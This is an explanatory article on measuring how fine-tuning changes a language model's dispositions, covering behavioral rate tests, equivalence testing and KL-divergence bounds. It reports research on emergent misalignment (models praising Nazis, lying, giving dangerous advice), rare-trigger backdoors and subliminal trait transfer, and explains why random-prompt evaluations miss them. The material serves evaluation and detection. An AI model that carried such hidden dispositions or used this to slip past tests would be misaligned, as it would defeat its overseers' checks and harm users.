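# Measuring how much a fine-tuning run changed a model's dispositions

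## What fine-tuning changes and what a disposition is

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a chat assistant, to teach it a specialist subject, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. A fine-tuning run often has effects beyond its aim. It can change the model's dispositions, meaning what the model tends to do across whole classes of situations, including ones unrelated to the training task. Some proposed measures of this change compare the model's answers before and after the run, while others compare the numbers stored inside it. Two measures can rank the same pair of runs differently.

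### The model and the update

A language model is a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over answers. It builds the distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃, … are the tokens of the answer. The weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine all of these probabilities. A user sees one answer drawn from the distribution, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

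The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning run, whatever training it already had, and the tuned model is the model after the run. The update is the tuned model's weights minus the starting model's weights.

Two kinds of training produce most updates. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the well-rewarded answers more probable. One common RL algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in four is right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answer's adjusted reward is +0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25. The training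 therefore makes the wrong answers less probable as well as making the right one more probable.

That subtraction affects how many directions the update spreads across. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and moved from SFT to RL one change at a time. They began with reference solutions, then switched to the model's own correct answers, then subtracted the group average, and finally ran full GRPO. RL concentrated the update in a few directions at every step size they tried, whereas SFT spread it out at moderate step sizes. The update became concentrated when they subtracted the group average, while replacing the reference solutions with the model's own answers had made little difference. So a detail of the algorithm can shape an update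 more than the source of the training answers does, at least in mathematics, the only subject tested.

Liu and colleagues studied updates in the form of a LoRA adapter, a cheap and very common way to fine-tune. The starting model stays frozen, and training adds a small correction to each of its weight matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the original matrix, B is a tall thin matrix with r columns, A is a short wide one with r rows, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two factors at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of the original matrix independently.

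### What counts as a disposition

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Fragility is the standard example of a disposition in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest account: a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C exactly when it would do M if C occurred. For fragility, C is being struck and M is breaking.

Language models need a graded version of this, because their answers come by chance. They also need a condition that covers many different prompts. A disposition, then, is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way across a class of situations, including situations that testers rarely try. In symbols:

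D(M, C) = the average, over prompts x in the class C, of the probability that the answer to x shows behavior M

The change a fine-tuning run makes to a disposition is D for the tuned model minus D for the starting model. A disposition profile lists these changes for several dispositions. Which disposition is measured depends on how the class C is defined. "Recommends poison when someone asks for a recipe" and "recommends poison when someone asks for a fish recipe" are different dispositions, and a model can have the second strongly while its average on the first stays low. A tendency that appears only under a particular condition is a conditional disposition, and it is called a backdoor if someone put it there on purpose.

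*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the word "propensity" for a disposition, distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Standard test theory models the chance of success on a task as a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises with the test-taker's capability. For propensities, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, because a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One test item in the paper offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance, worth $5 on average, and a timid one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate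 the expected values correctly.

A single output is one draw from the model's output distribution. If a model gives a harmful answer to 0.67% of prompts, about one in 150, then one harmless answer is almost no evidence about that rate, and one harmful answer does not show that fine-tuning raised it.

Values are harder to separate from dispositions, and usage varies. Romero and colleagues include ten values among their 28 propensities and define values as socially shared normative standards that guide behavior. On that definition, we can measure a model's dispositions but must infer its values from a pattern of several dispositions. A model that valued power would presumably show it when it negotiates, when it asks for access to a computer system and when it gives political advice. But a model could also show any one of these tendencies by imitation, without holding the standard. Psychologists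 also distinguish valuing power from needing it, and Romero and colleagues leave open whether that distinction holds for artificial agents.

A model can keep a disposition that no test has shown, because something outside the model can mask it. Philosophers give the example of a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass will survive a blow, though most would say it is still fragile. Similarly, a filter that blocks harmful answers before they reach the user masks the model's disposition to produce them without changing the model's probabilities.

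More often, nothing masks the disposition, but the testers never create the condition that would reveal it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a Gemma model with a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They used two automated methods to look for systematic differences between the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. Both methods detected that the trained version gave shorter and less detailed answers, a real side effect of the training, but neither detected the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the assumption a chance to show, and even on those it rarely did.

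### Why reading the training data is not enough

Reading the training data is not a reliable way to infer how fine-tuning will change a model. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models on programming tasks whose example answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. In conversations unrelated to code, the tuned models went on to praise Nazis, lie about matters of fact and give dangerous medical advice. Anyone who read the dataset beforehand would have predicted a model that writes insecure code, because the text contained none of these other behaviors.

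Diluting the bad data with harmless data makes the result harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The standard test accurately measured the model's disposition on the usual questions but missed one that depended on the fishing context.

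The training data may contain no trace of the trait at all. In subliminal learning, a teacher model instructed to love an animal writes continuations of number sequences, and a student model trained on the numbers picks up the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, keeping only those made of three-digit numbers and separators. In the test with wolves, the student mentioned the animal in 8.9% of its answers to test questions before training, 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter, and 1.0% after training with a rank-2 adapter. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile,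 which makes sabotage by this route somewhat less worrying. But inspecting the data still wouldn't show whether the trait will transfer, because the numbers look equally harmless whatever the adapter's rank.

The training method matters for more ordinary traits too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models toward each of 24 traits and scored every result on the other 23. The typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, SFT toward cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. When SFT and GRPO targeted the same trait, their side effects had a rank correlation of only 0.42 (1 would mean the same ordering throughout). The side effects of SFT on different models were more alike, with a correlation of 0.71. Claude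 Opus 5.5's forecasts, made from descriptions of the tests, had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured side effects. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that one can predict which prompts will elicit emergent misalignment. They fed the training prompts and a set of test prompts to the starting model and recorded its activations, the vectors of numbers inside the model at a given layer and token. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the center of the training prompts' activations, the more harmful the tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 at the best layer for each model. Training data rewritten as code also produced roughly half as much misalignment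 as the same content written as advice.

This is good evidence that the change follows a pattern, but the content of the training data is not enough to predict it, since a change of format halved the effect. The prediction requires the starting model's activations as well as the data, and it ranks prompts by risk without giving the size of the change.

### Where to measure, and what to ask

A fine-tuning run changes a model's weights. On any given prompt, the new weights produce new activations, which produce new output probabilities. Sampling from these probabilities gives the behavior that people see. One can measure the change at each of these stages, and also count the bits needed to write the weight update down well enough to reproduce its effect.

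A change that is large by one measure may be small by another. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes the amount of training data, the size of the update, and the number of bits that a particular model needs to keep the new behavior. A long run on a huge dataset may teach a model something that a very short file could have conveyed. Liu and colleagues review earlier comparisons of SFT and RL, which also found differences on separate measures. RL tends to keep the output distribution closer to the starting model's and to change fewer weights. SFT quickly creates specialized features in the activations, which then settle, while RL changes the features less but continues to change them.

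The measures also differ in whether they capture the size, direction, or content of a change. Size is a single number, and a run that makes a model kinder can get the same score as one that makes it crueler. Direction is whether the model shows more or less of a named trait, such as harmfulness or flattery. Content is the hardest to determine, because the investigator has no name for the difference in advance and has to find one.

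### An example with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand makes these differences concrete. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both 0 at the start, and it gives either a harmful or a harmless answer. Its prompts come in two kinds. Common prompts make up 99.9% of the total and rare prompts the other 0.1%. The log-odds of a harmful answer, ln(p / (1 − p)) where p is its probability, are

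−5 + w₁ on common prompts, and −5 + w₂ on rare prompts.

The logistic curve from test theory, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts log-odds back into a probability. At −5 this gives 0.67%, so the starting model gives a harmful answer about once in 150 on both kinds of prompt. We can compare two fine-tuning runs of this model. Update A changes only w₂, setting it to 10, while update B changes only w₁, setting it to −10.

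| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Harmful rate, common prompts | Harmful rate, rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| After update A | 0 | 10 | 0.67% | 99.3% |
| After update B | −10 | 0 | 0.00003% | 0.67% |

Update A produces the simplest kind of conditional disposition. The tuned model behaves exactly like the starting model on common prompts, but its answers to rare prompts are almost always harmful. A tester who draws 100 prompts at random has a nine-in-ten chance of drawing no rare ones. Update B resembles successful safety training. It nearly eliminates harmful answers to common prompts and leaves the rate of harmful answers to rare prompts unchanged.

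Which update is larger, A or B? Update A reverses the model's usual answer to one prompt in every 1,000 and leaves the other 999 unchanged. Update B changes the answer odds on those 999, though most of them would have received a harmless answer anyway.

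## Measuring a change in dispositions directly

The direct way to compare updates A and B is to give the starting model and each tuned model the same prompts, then subtract the starting model's count of harmful answers from each tuned model's count. This estimates the change in a disposition itself, so it is the standard for judging every indirect measure. A distance between weights is evidence about dispositions only if it tends to be larger when tested behavior has changed more. But behavioral tests also have errors. A rate based on too few answers is uncertain, and the choice of questions, the judge and the side effects of ordinary training can each change a score as much as the effect under study.

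### Estimating a rate

If k of n answers are harmful, the estimated rate is k/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. For the starting model, with p = 0.67% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points. The expected number of harmful answers is about seven, and four or ten would not be unusual.

If no harmful answer appears, putting k/n in place of p gives an error of zero, which is obviously wrong. The usual remedy is to find the highest true rate at which n harmless answers in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

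(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero harmful answers in 1,000 therefore leave room for a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

A test with 1,000 random prompts would probably detect update B. The starting model would give about seven harmful answers and the tuned model almost certainly none. If the two rates were equal, all seven would come from the starting model only one time in 128. The test would not show how large the improvement is, because the tuned model's true rate is about 0.0007%, more than 400 times below the 0.3% limit.

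Update A is much harder to detect. The chance that 1,000 random prompts include no rare ones is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and in that case the two models behave identically on everything tested. If one rare prompt turns up, it adds one harmful answer to the seven or so expected anyway. Over all prompts, the harmful rate rises only from 0.67% to 0.77%, and an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 115,000 answers from each model. Sampling ten answers to every prompt would help, since a rare prompt would then stand out with nearly ten harmful answers. But the tester would still need about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including a rare one.

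Real fine-tuning runs pose the same problem. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a Qwen model fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret strings without leaking information through its running time. The model fails when it uses a plain equality check. Samples of 2,000 answers each from the original and fine-tuned models typically contained no failures. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but the samples were too small to show whether fine-tuning had helped. Establishing that it had took a few hundred thousand answers.

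Their cheaper method, ALE, measures the failure where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare. It mixes the two models' probabilities for each next token:

log p_α = log p_start + α × (log p_start − log p_tuned) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the starting model. Values above 0 move further from the tuned model and bring back the failure that fine-tuning suppressed. For update B on common prompts, α = 0.2 gives log-odds of −3 and a harmful rate of 4.7%, so 1,000 answers contain about 47 harmful ones. The token probabilities of those answers give the slope of the log rate at that point, about 9.5 per unit of α. Extrapolating along that slope to α = −1 gives an estimated rate of 0.00005%, against a true rate of 0.00003%. On 41 real test cases, 37 of the ALE estimates came within a factor of three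 of direct measurement. The method requires choosing the failure and the set of prompts in advance, so it would not find update A's rare prompts.

Rare failures matter because far more people use a model than test it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur after public release. One response is to extrapolate from a small set of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates each prompt's probability of a bad answer, tracks how that probability grows from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1%, and extends the trend to the worst 0.001%. This works when the probability rises gradually across prompts. Update A has no gradual rise, since every common prompt has the same 0.67% rate and the rare ones have a rate of 99.3%.

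### Showing that nothing changed

Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are the same, because a small or noisy test seldom detects a difference even when there is one. The standard way to show equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST), which *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) applies to translation scores. The tester first chooses a margin ε, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The tester concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin only if the data rule out both a rise of ε or more and a fall of ε or more.

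In *MoE-Sieve* (2026), a reduced form of LoRA fine-tuning differed from the full form by an average of 0.30 points on one task over eight pairs of runs. The ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.771), but TOST did not establish equivalence within 2 points either (p = 0.065), because the runs varied so much that the 95% interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64. Conversely, in *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, four models showed statistically significant differences between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points and all fell within the 10-point margin.

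The result depends on the margin, so testers should choose it before seeing the data and justify the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin the data support. For a large sample, that is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. The same calculation with a small-sample correction gives about 2.2 points for the *MoE-Sieve* example. Readers can then decide whether 2.2 points is small enough.

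However, a change can be severe on rare prompts and still fall within a margin set for the average rate. Suppose a tester sets ε at half a percentage point and collects 10,000 answers to random prompts from each version of the two-weight model. Update A would nearly always pass, and should, because it raises the average by only 0.1 points. The rare prompts need a separate test with its own margin.

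### One score or eight

Research on emergent misalignment has mostly relied on one number, the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues chose, or to a longer list of 56. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that instead reports a disposition profile covering eight behaviors: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The benchmark has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each behavior.

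The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that induce emergent misalignment, which made 104 runs. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not score as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. For each behavior they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This is the increase divided by the largest increase possible. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2. The adjustment matters most for deception, where the starting models had rates between 46% and 70%.

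The eight-question score was a good measure of the overall size of the change, correlating at 0.84 with the average Δ, but a much worse measure of which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of runs with identical eight-question scores, the behavior that differed most within a pair differed by a median of 0.28, while redrawing the test items for a single run produced differences of only 0.07. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, though their discrimination had risen by 0.18.

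Some of this disagreement may come from the judges. Deception accounted for 63% of the largest differences and was also among the behaviors on which the two judge models agreed least with a human annotator. Their agreement with the annotator was 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discrimination accounted for another 21%, with agreement of 0.61 and 0.57, so low agreement on deception can't explain all of the disagreement. A bigger limitation is that Domingues and colleagues did each run only once. Two repeats of the same run might also have different profiles, and the 0.07 does not include that variation.

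### Judges, questions and lost ability

A measured misalignment rate depends on the scoring method. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one fixed set of answers several times. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge model and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. They also note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some fewer than ten. Asking eight questions 50 times each gives 400 answers but samples only eight situations. The standard error formula assumes that the answers are independent draws from the whole class of prompts, so it would understate the uncertainty.

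Changing the questions can reverse the direction of the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and tested them on four sets of unsafe requests. After training on grade-school mathematics, Llama-8B was safer on one set and less safe on another. Changing the judge had a similar effect on the results for Llama-1B. As training continued, one judge labelled fewer answers as harmful while another labelled more as complying with the request.

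The same experiments show how lost ability can look like a change in values. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, some models began to answer safety questions with single letters too. A reply of "C" to a request for criminal advice is useless, but the safety classifier, Llama Guard, labeled many such replies unsafe. It flagged 48.7% of answers from the most accurate science-trained version of Qwen-4B, up from 27.0% before training. From those rates alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the science questions had made the model dangerous.

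EMERGE deals with this by discarding incoherent answers and testing general ability separately. Neither step fully solves the problem. The share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 points on average, so its misalignment scores are based on fewer and perhaps unrepresentative answers. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average Δ, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points on the ability tests. But across all runs, loss of ability correlated only weakly with the four behaviors most easily confused with it, such as hallucination. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Scores on those four behaviors rose by 0.26 on average in the models trained on bad answers and fell by 0.02 in the controls, while ability scores were similar. Most of the measured change therefore came from the content of the bad answers.

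A comparison between runs can also mislead when the scores are right. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 examples of good advice, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. This effect depended largely on length, as the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid drop disappeared and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Even if the judge scored every answer correctly in both experiments, the first experiment alone would have made good advice seem more effective than it was.

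### Training with no intended trait

Training data can change a model's dispositions even when it isn't meant to instill a trait. As a control in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on number sequences or worked mathematics problems from a teacher model that hadn't been told to prefer any animal. They tracked how likely the small models were to name particular animals as their favorite. Some probabilities rose, others fell, and a few spiked and then returned to their starting values. A test at the end of training would miss those spikes, and its result would depend partly on when training stopped.

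The more likely the model was to choose an animal at the start, the more that probability varied during training. The correlation between the initial probability and the standard deviation during training was 0.83 for the mathematics data and 0.87 for the number sequences. This is partly arithmetic, since a change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a 50% rate by 2.5 points but a 1% rate by only 0.1. Whatever the cause, a two-point rise in a reported percentage means less for a common behavior than for a rare one.

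For emergent misalignment, the relevant control is a model trained on odd but harmless data. Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological answers. Their judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent responses as misaligned, respectively. A study that finds 6% misalignment after training on bad advice therefore does not show that the model became misaligned because the advice was bad.

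In an October 2026 study, Hunter and colleagues measured how pushing a model toward one trait changes its other traits. They used SFT on 50 example answers, GRPO with a judge's score as the reward, a system prompt, or eight examples in the prompt, and tested each trait with at least 100 questions. As a neutral control, they also trained three copies of each model on similar data meant to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the control training moved traits about half as far as targeted training typically moved the traits it wasn't aimed at.

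Whatever a run targeted, it also tended to make Qwen3.5-9B claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. This shared drift was back toward the base model, the version from before Qwen's developers trained it as an assistant. Across traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because both quantities are differences from the same baseline score and so share its errors. Controlling for the baseline lowered the correlation to 0.72, which still suggests that many kinds of fine-tuning partly undo a model's earlier training.

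The traits also moved in groups. A factor analysis, which looks for traits that rise and fall together, found three clusters in all three models. The first joined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user moved in the opposite direction from punitiveness and spite. The third joined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together the clusters accounted for about half the variance, so a short profile could capture much of a change but would also miss much of it.

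Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to forecast the side effects of SFT:

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with measured side effects |
|---|---|
| Same SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift: average side effect of training toward other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO toward the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | 0.35 |
| Neutral training | 0.34 |
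| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

The drift forecast ignores which trait the training targeted, but it did as well as a system prompt that named the trait. Much of the change that a before-and-after test detects may therefore be how that model usually responds to any training. None of the forecasts is accurate enough to replace testing the tuned model.

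### What a good yardstick needs

A behavioral test needs a profile, a control run, a capability check and an equivalence margin before it can serve as the standard for other measures. The control run should use the same prompts, training settings and amount of data as the tuned model's run, but with ordinary answers of similar length. Subtracting the control's change from the tuned model's change leaves the part due to the training content. Both runs need several random seeds, because a single pair of runs is not enough to distinguish the effect of that content from chance.

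A profile also makes false alarms more likely. With eight independent behaviors and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third, so anyone reporting a change has to correct for the number of tests. Claiming that nothing changed requires no correction if all eight behaviors must pass an equivalence test. EMERGE includes the profile, the controls and the capability checks, but it uses one seed per run and sets no equivalence margin.

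Even a test with all of these parts covers only the conditions someone thought to include. The profile can catch update A reliably only if it has a separate entry for the rare prompts, so the tester has to know that they exist.

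## Divergence between the outputs of the two models

A divergence compares the probabilities that the two models assign to every possible answer. Unlike a behavioral test, which counts answers that show a chosen behavior, it doesn't need a list of behaviors. It requires access to the models' probabilities and a fixed set of reference prompts on which to compare them.

### KL divergence and total variation

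Most studies use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions P and Q over the answers y to one prompt,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's two probabilities, weighted by how often P produces that answer. The sum is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

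KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Forward KL, KL(starting model‖tuned model), averages over the starting model's answers and is large when the tuned model has nearly stopped giving answers that the starting model gave. Reverse KL, KL(tuned model‖starting model), averages over the tuned model's answers and is large when the tuned model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave.

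Total variation distance is simpler:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance between P and Q, the two models' distributions over answers to a prompt, lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of answers. The answers that show a particular behavior form one such set, so the behavior's rate on that prompt can't change by more than the total variation distance.

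In the two-weight example, update B cuts the harmful rate on common prompts from 0.67% to 0.00003%. The logarithm of the probability ratio is about 10 for a harmful answer and −0.0067 for a harmless one, so

forward KL ≈ 0.0067 × 10 − 0.9933 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.060 nats

Reverse KL is much smaller, because the tuned model almost never gives the harmful answers whose probability changed most. Update A changes nothing on common prompts and has a KL of 4.93 nats in both directions on rare ones. Averaging over all prompts gives:

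| Average over all prompts | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.0049 | 0.060 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.0049 | 0.0067 |
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.0067 |

All three measures rank B as the larger change, although B makes the model safer and A gives it a hidden harmful tendency. The ranking depends on the reference prompts. If half of them were rare prompts, A would score about 2.5 nats and B at most 0.03. But only someone who already suspected a problem with the rare prompts would choose such a set.

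A divergence also doesn't show the direction of the change. A run that exactly undid update B would bring the harmful answers back, but its forward KL would equal B's reverse KL, and its reverse KL would equal B's forward KL.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions at each position, averaged over answers drawn from P. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token KL, which many papers report.

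Per-token and per-answer reverse KL can rank runs very differently. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B to match a copy of the same model that had seen extra help, such as a worked solution. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.15. An adapter trained on logic puzzles had the highest per-token KL, 4.10 nats, but its answers were 5 tokens long, so the total was 20.6 nats. A mathematics adapter had a per-token KL of 0.09 nats but accumulated 40.4 nats over answers of about 553 tokens. Anyone comparing KL figures from different papers therefore has to check which measure each paper used.

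### Estimating a divergence from samples

The set of possible answers is too large to sum over, so testers estimate KL by sampling. The simplest estimate draws answers from P and averages ln P(y) − ln Q(y) over them. It is noisy when a few rare answers account for most of the divergence. For update B's forward KL, about seven harmful answers in 1,000 contribute nearly all of the divergence, and the standard error is 0.026 nats against a true value of 0.060. A sample with no harmful answers would give an estimate of −0.0067, even though the true KL cannot be negative.

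A more precise method computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled answer, then adds up the results. In the two-weight model, where an answer is effectively one token, this removes the sampling error on each prompt. The choice of prompts still introduces error, which is serious for update A because the estimated divergence is exactly zero if a random sample includes no rare prompts.

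The answers must be sampled from the starting model for forward KL and from the tuned model for reverse KL. Davion and Rui used the tuned model's answers but always took the most probable next token. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it uses one answer per prompt, so it only approximates the average in the definition.

To estimate total variation, the tester samples answers y from P and averages max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)). Each value lies between 0 and 1, so extreme ratios have little effect on the average. Total variation over whole answers is not a sum over tokens. In a long answer, many small differences in token probabilities multiply into a large difference in the answer's probability, so total variation tends toward 1 even if a reader would find the two models' answers similar.

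### How much a small divergence allows

A small KL does limit how far behavior can change. The limit comes from Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

For a single behavior M, the proof takes a few lines. Sort the answers into those that show M and those that do not. Merging answers into groups can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. If p and q are the rates of M under P and Q, then

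KL(P‖Q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²

To see why the last step holds, subtract its right-hand side from the middle expression. The difference is 0 when q = p, and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, the second factor is never negative, so the difference cannot fall below 0 as q moves away from p in either direction. Rearranging gives

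|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

On a single prompt, the rate of any behavior can change by at most the square root of half the KL. At 0.02 nats per answer, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This limit holds for both forward and reverse KL, so a tester who has both can use the smaller one. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, extend the reasoning to any score between 0 and 1, but they state the limit as √(2 × KL), which is twice as large as necessary and would allow 20 points here.

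The bound quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. A per-token KL of 0.01 nats adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and √(2/2) = 1 allows a change of 100 points. The adapters with 20 and 40 nats per answer are far beyond that. The bound can still help with behavior that shows at the very start of an answer, because only the tokens up to that point count. If a refusal can be recognized from the first two tokens, and each contributes 0.01 nats, the refusal rate can change by at most 10 points however long the answer is.

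Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee in another way. The average rate of a behavior can change by at most √(average KL/2), which is 5.0 points for update A, and the actual change is 0.1 points. But on the rare prompts, where the KL is 4.93 nats, the bound exceeds 100 points and so doesn't limit the change, and the harmful rate rises by almost 99 points.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt used to measure the KL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound of this type for forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. The bound limits the drop in an earlier task's score by the per-token KL on that task's prompts, measured along answers from the old model. Nobody can list all the earlier tasks for a general-purpose model, so most researchers measure KL on the new task's prompts and hope it predicts changes elsewhere. Pinsker's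 inequality gives no reason to expect this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The main evidence comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, on picking up a can. In each comparison they trained many models with SFT and with RL, varying settings such as the learning rate. For RL they used GRPO on the language models and a related algorithm, REINFORCE, on the robot model. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty on divergence. They measured forgetting in the language models with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming, and in the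 robot model by testing it on opening and closing drawers.

RL improved the new skill and left earlier abilities almost intact. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much more of those abilities, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off at all three sizes.

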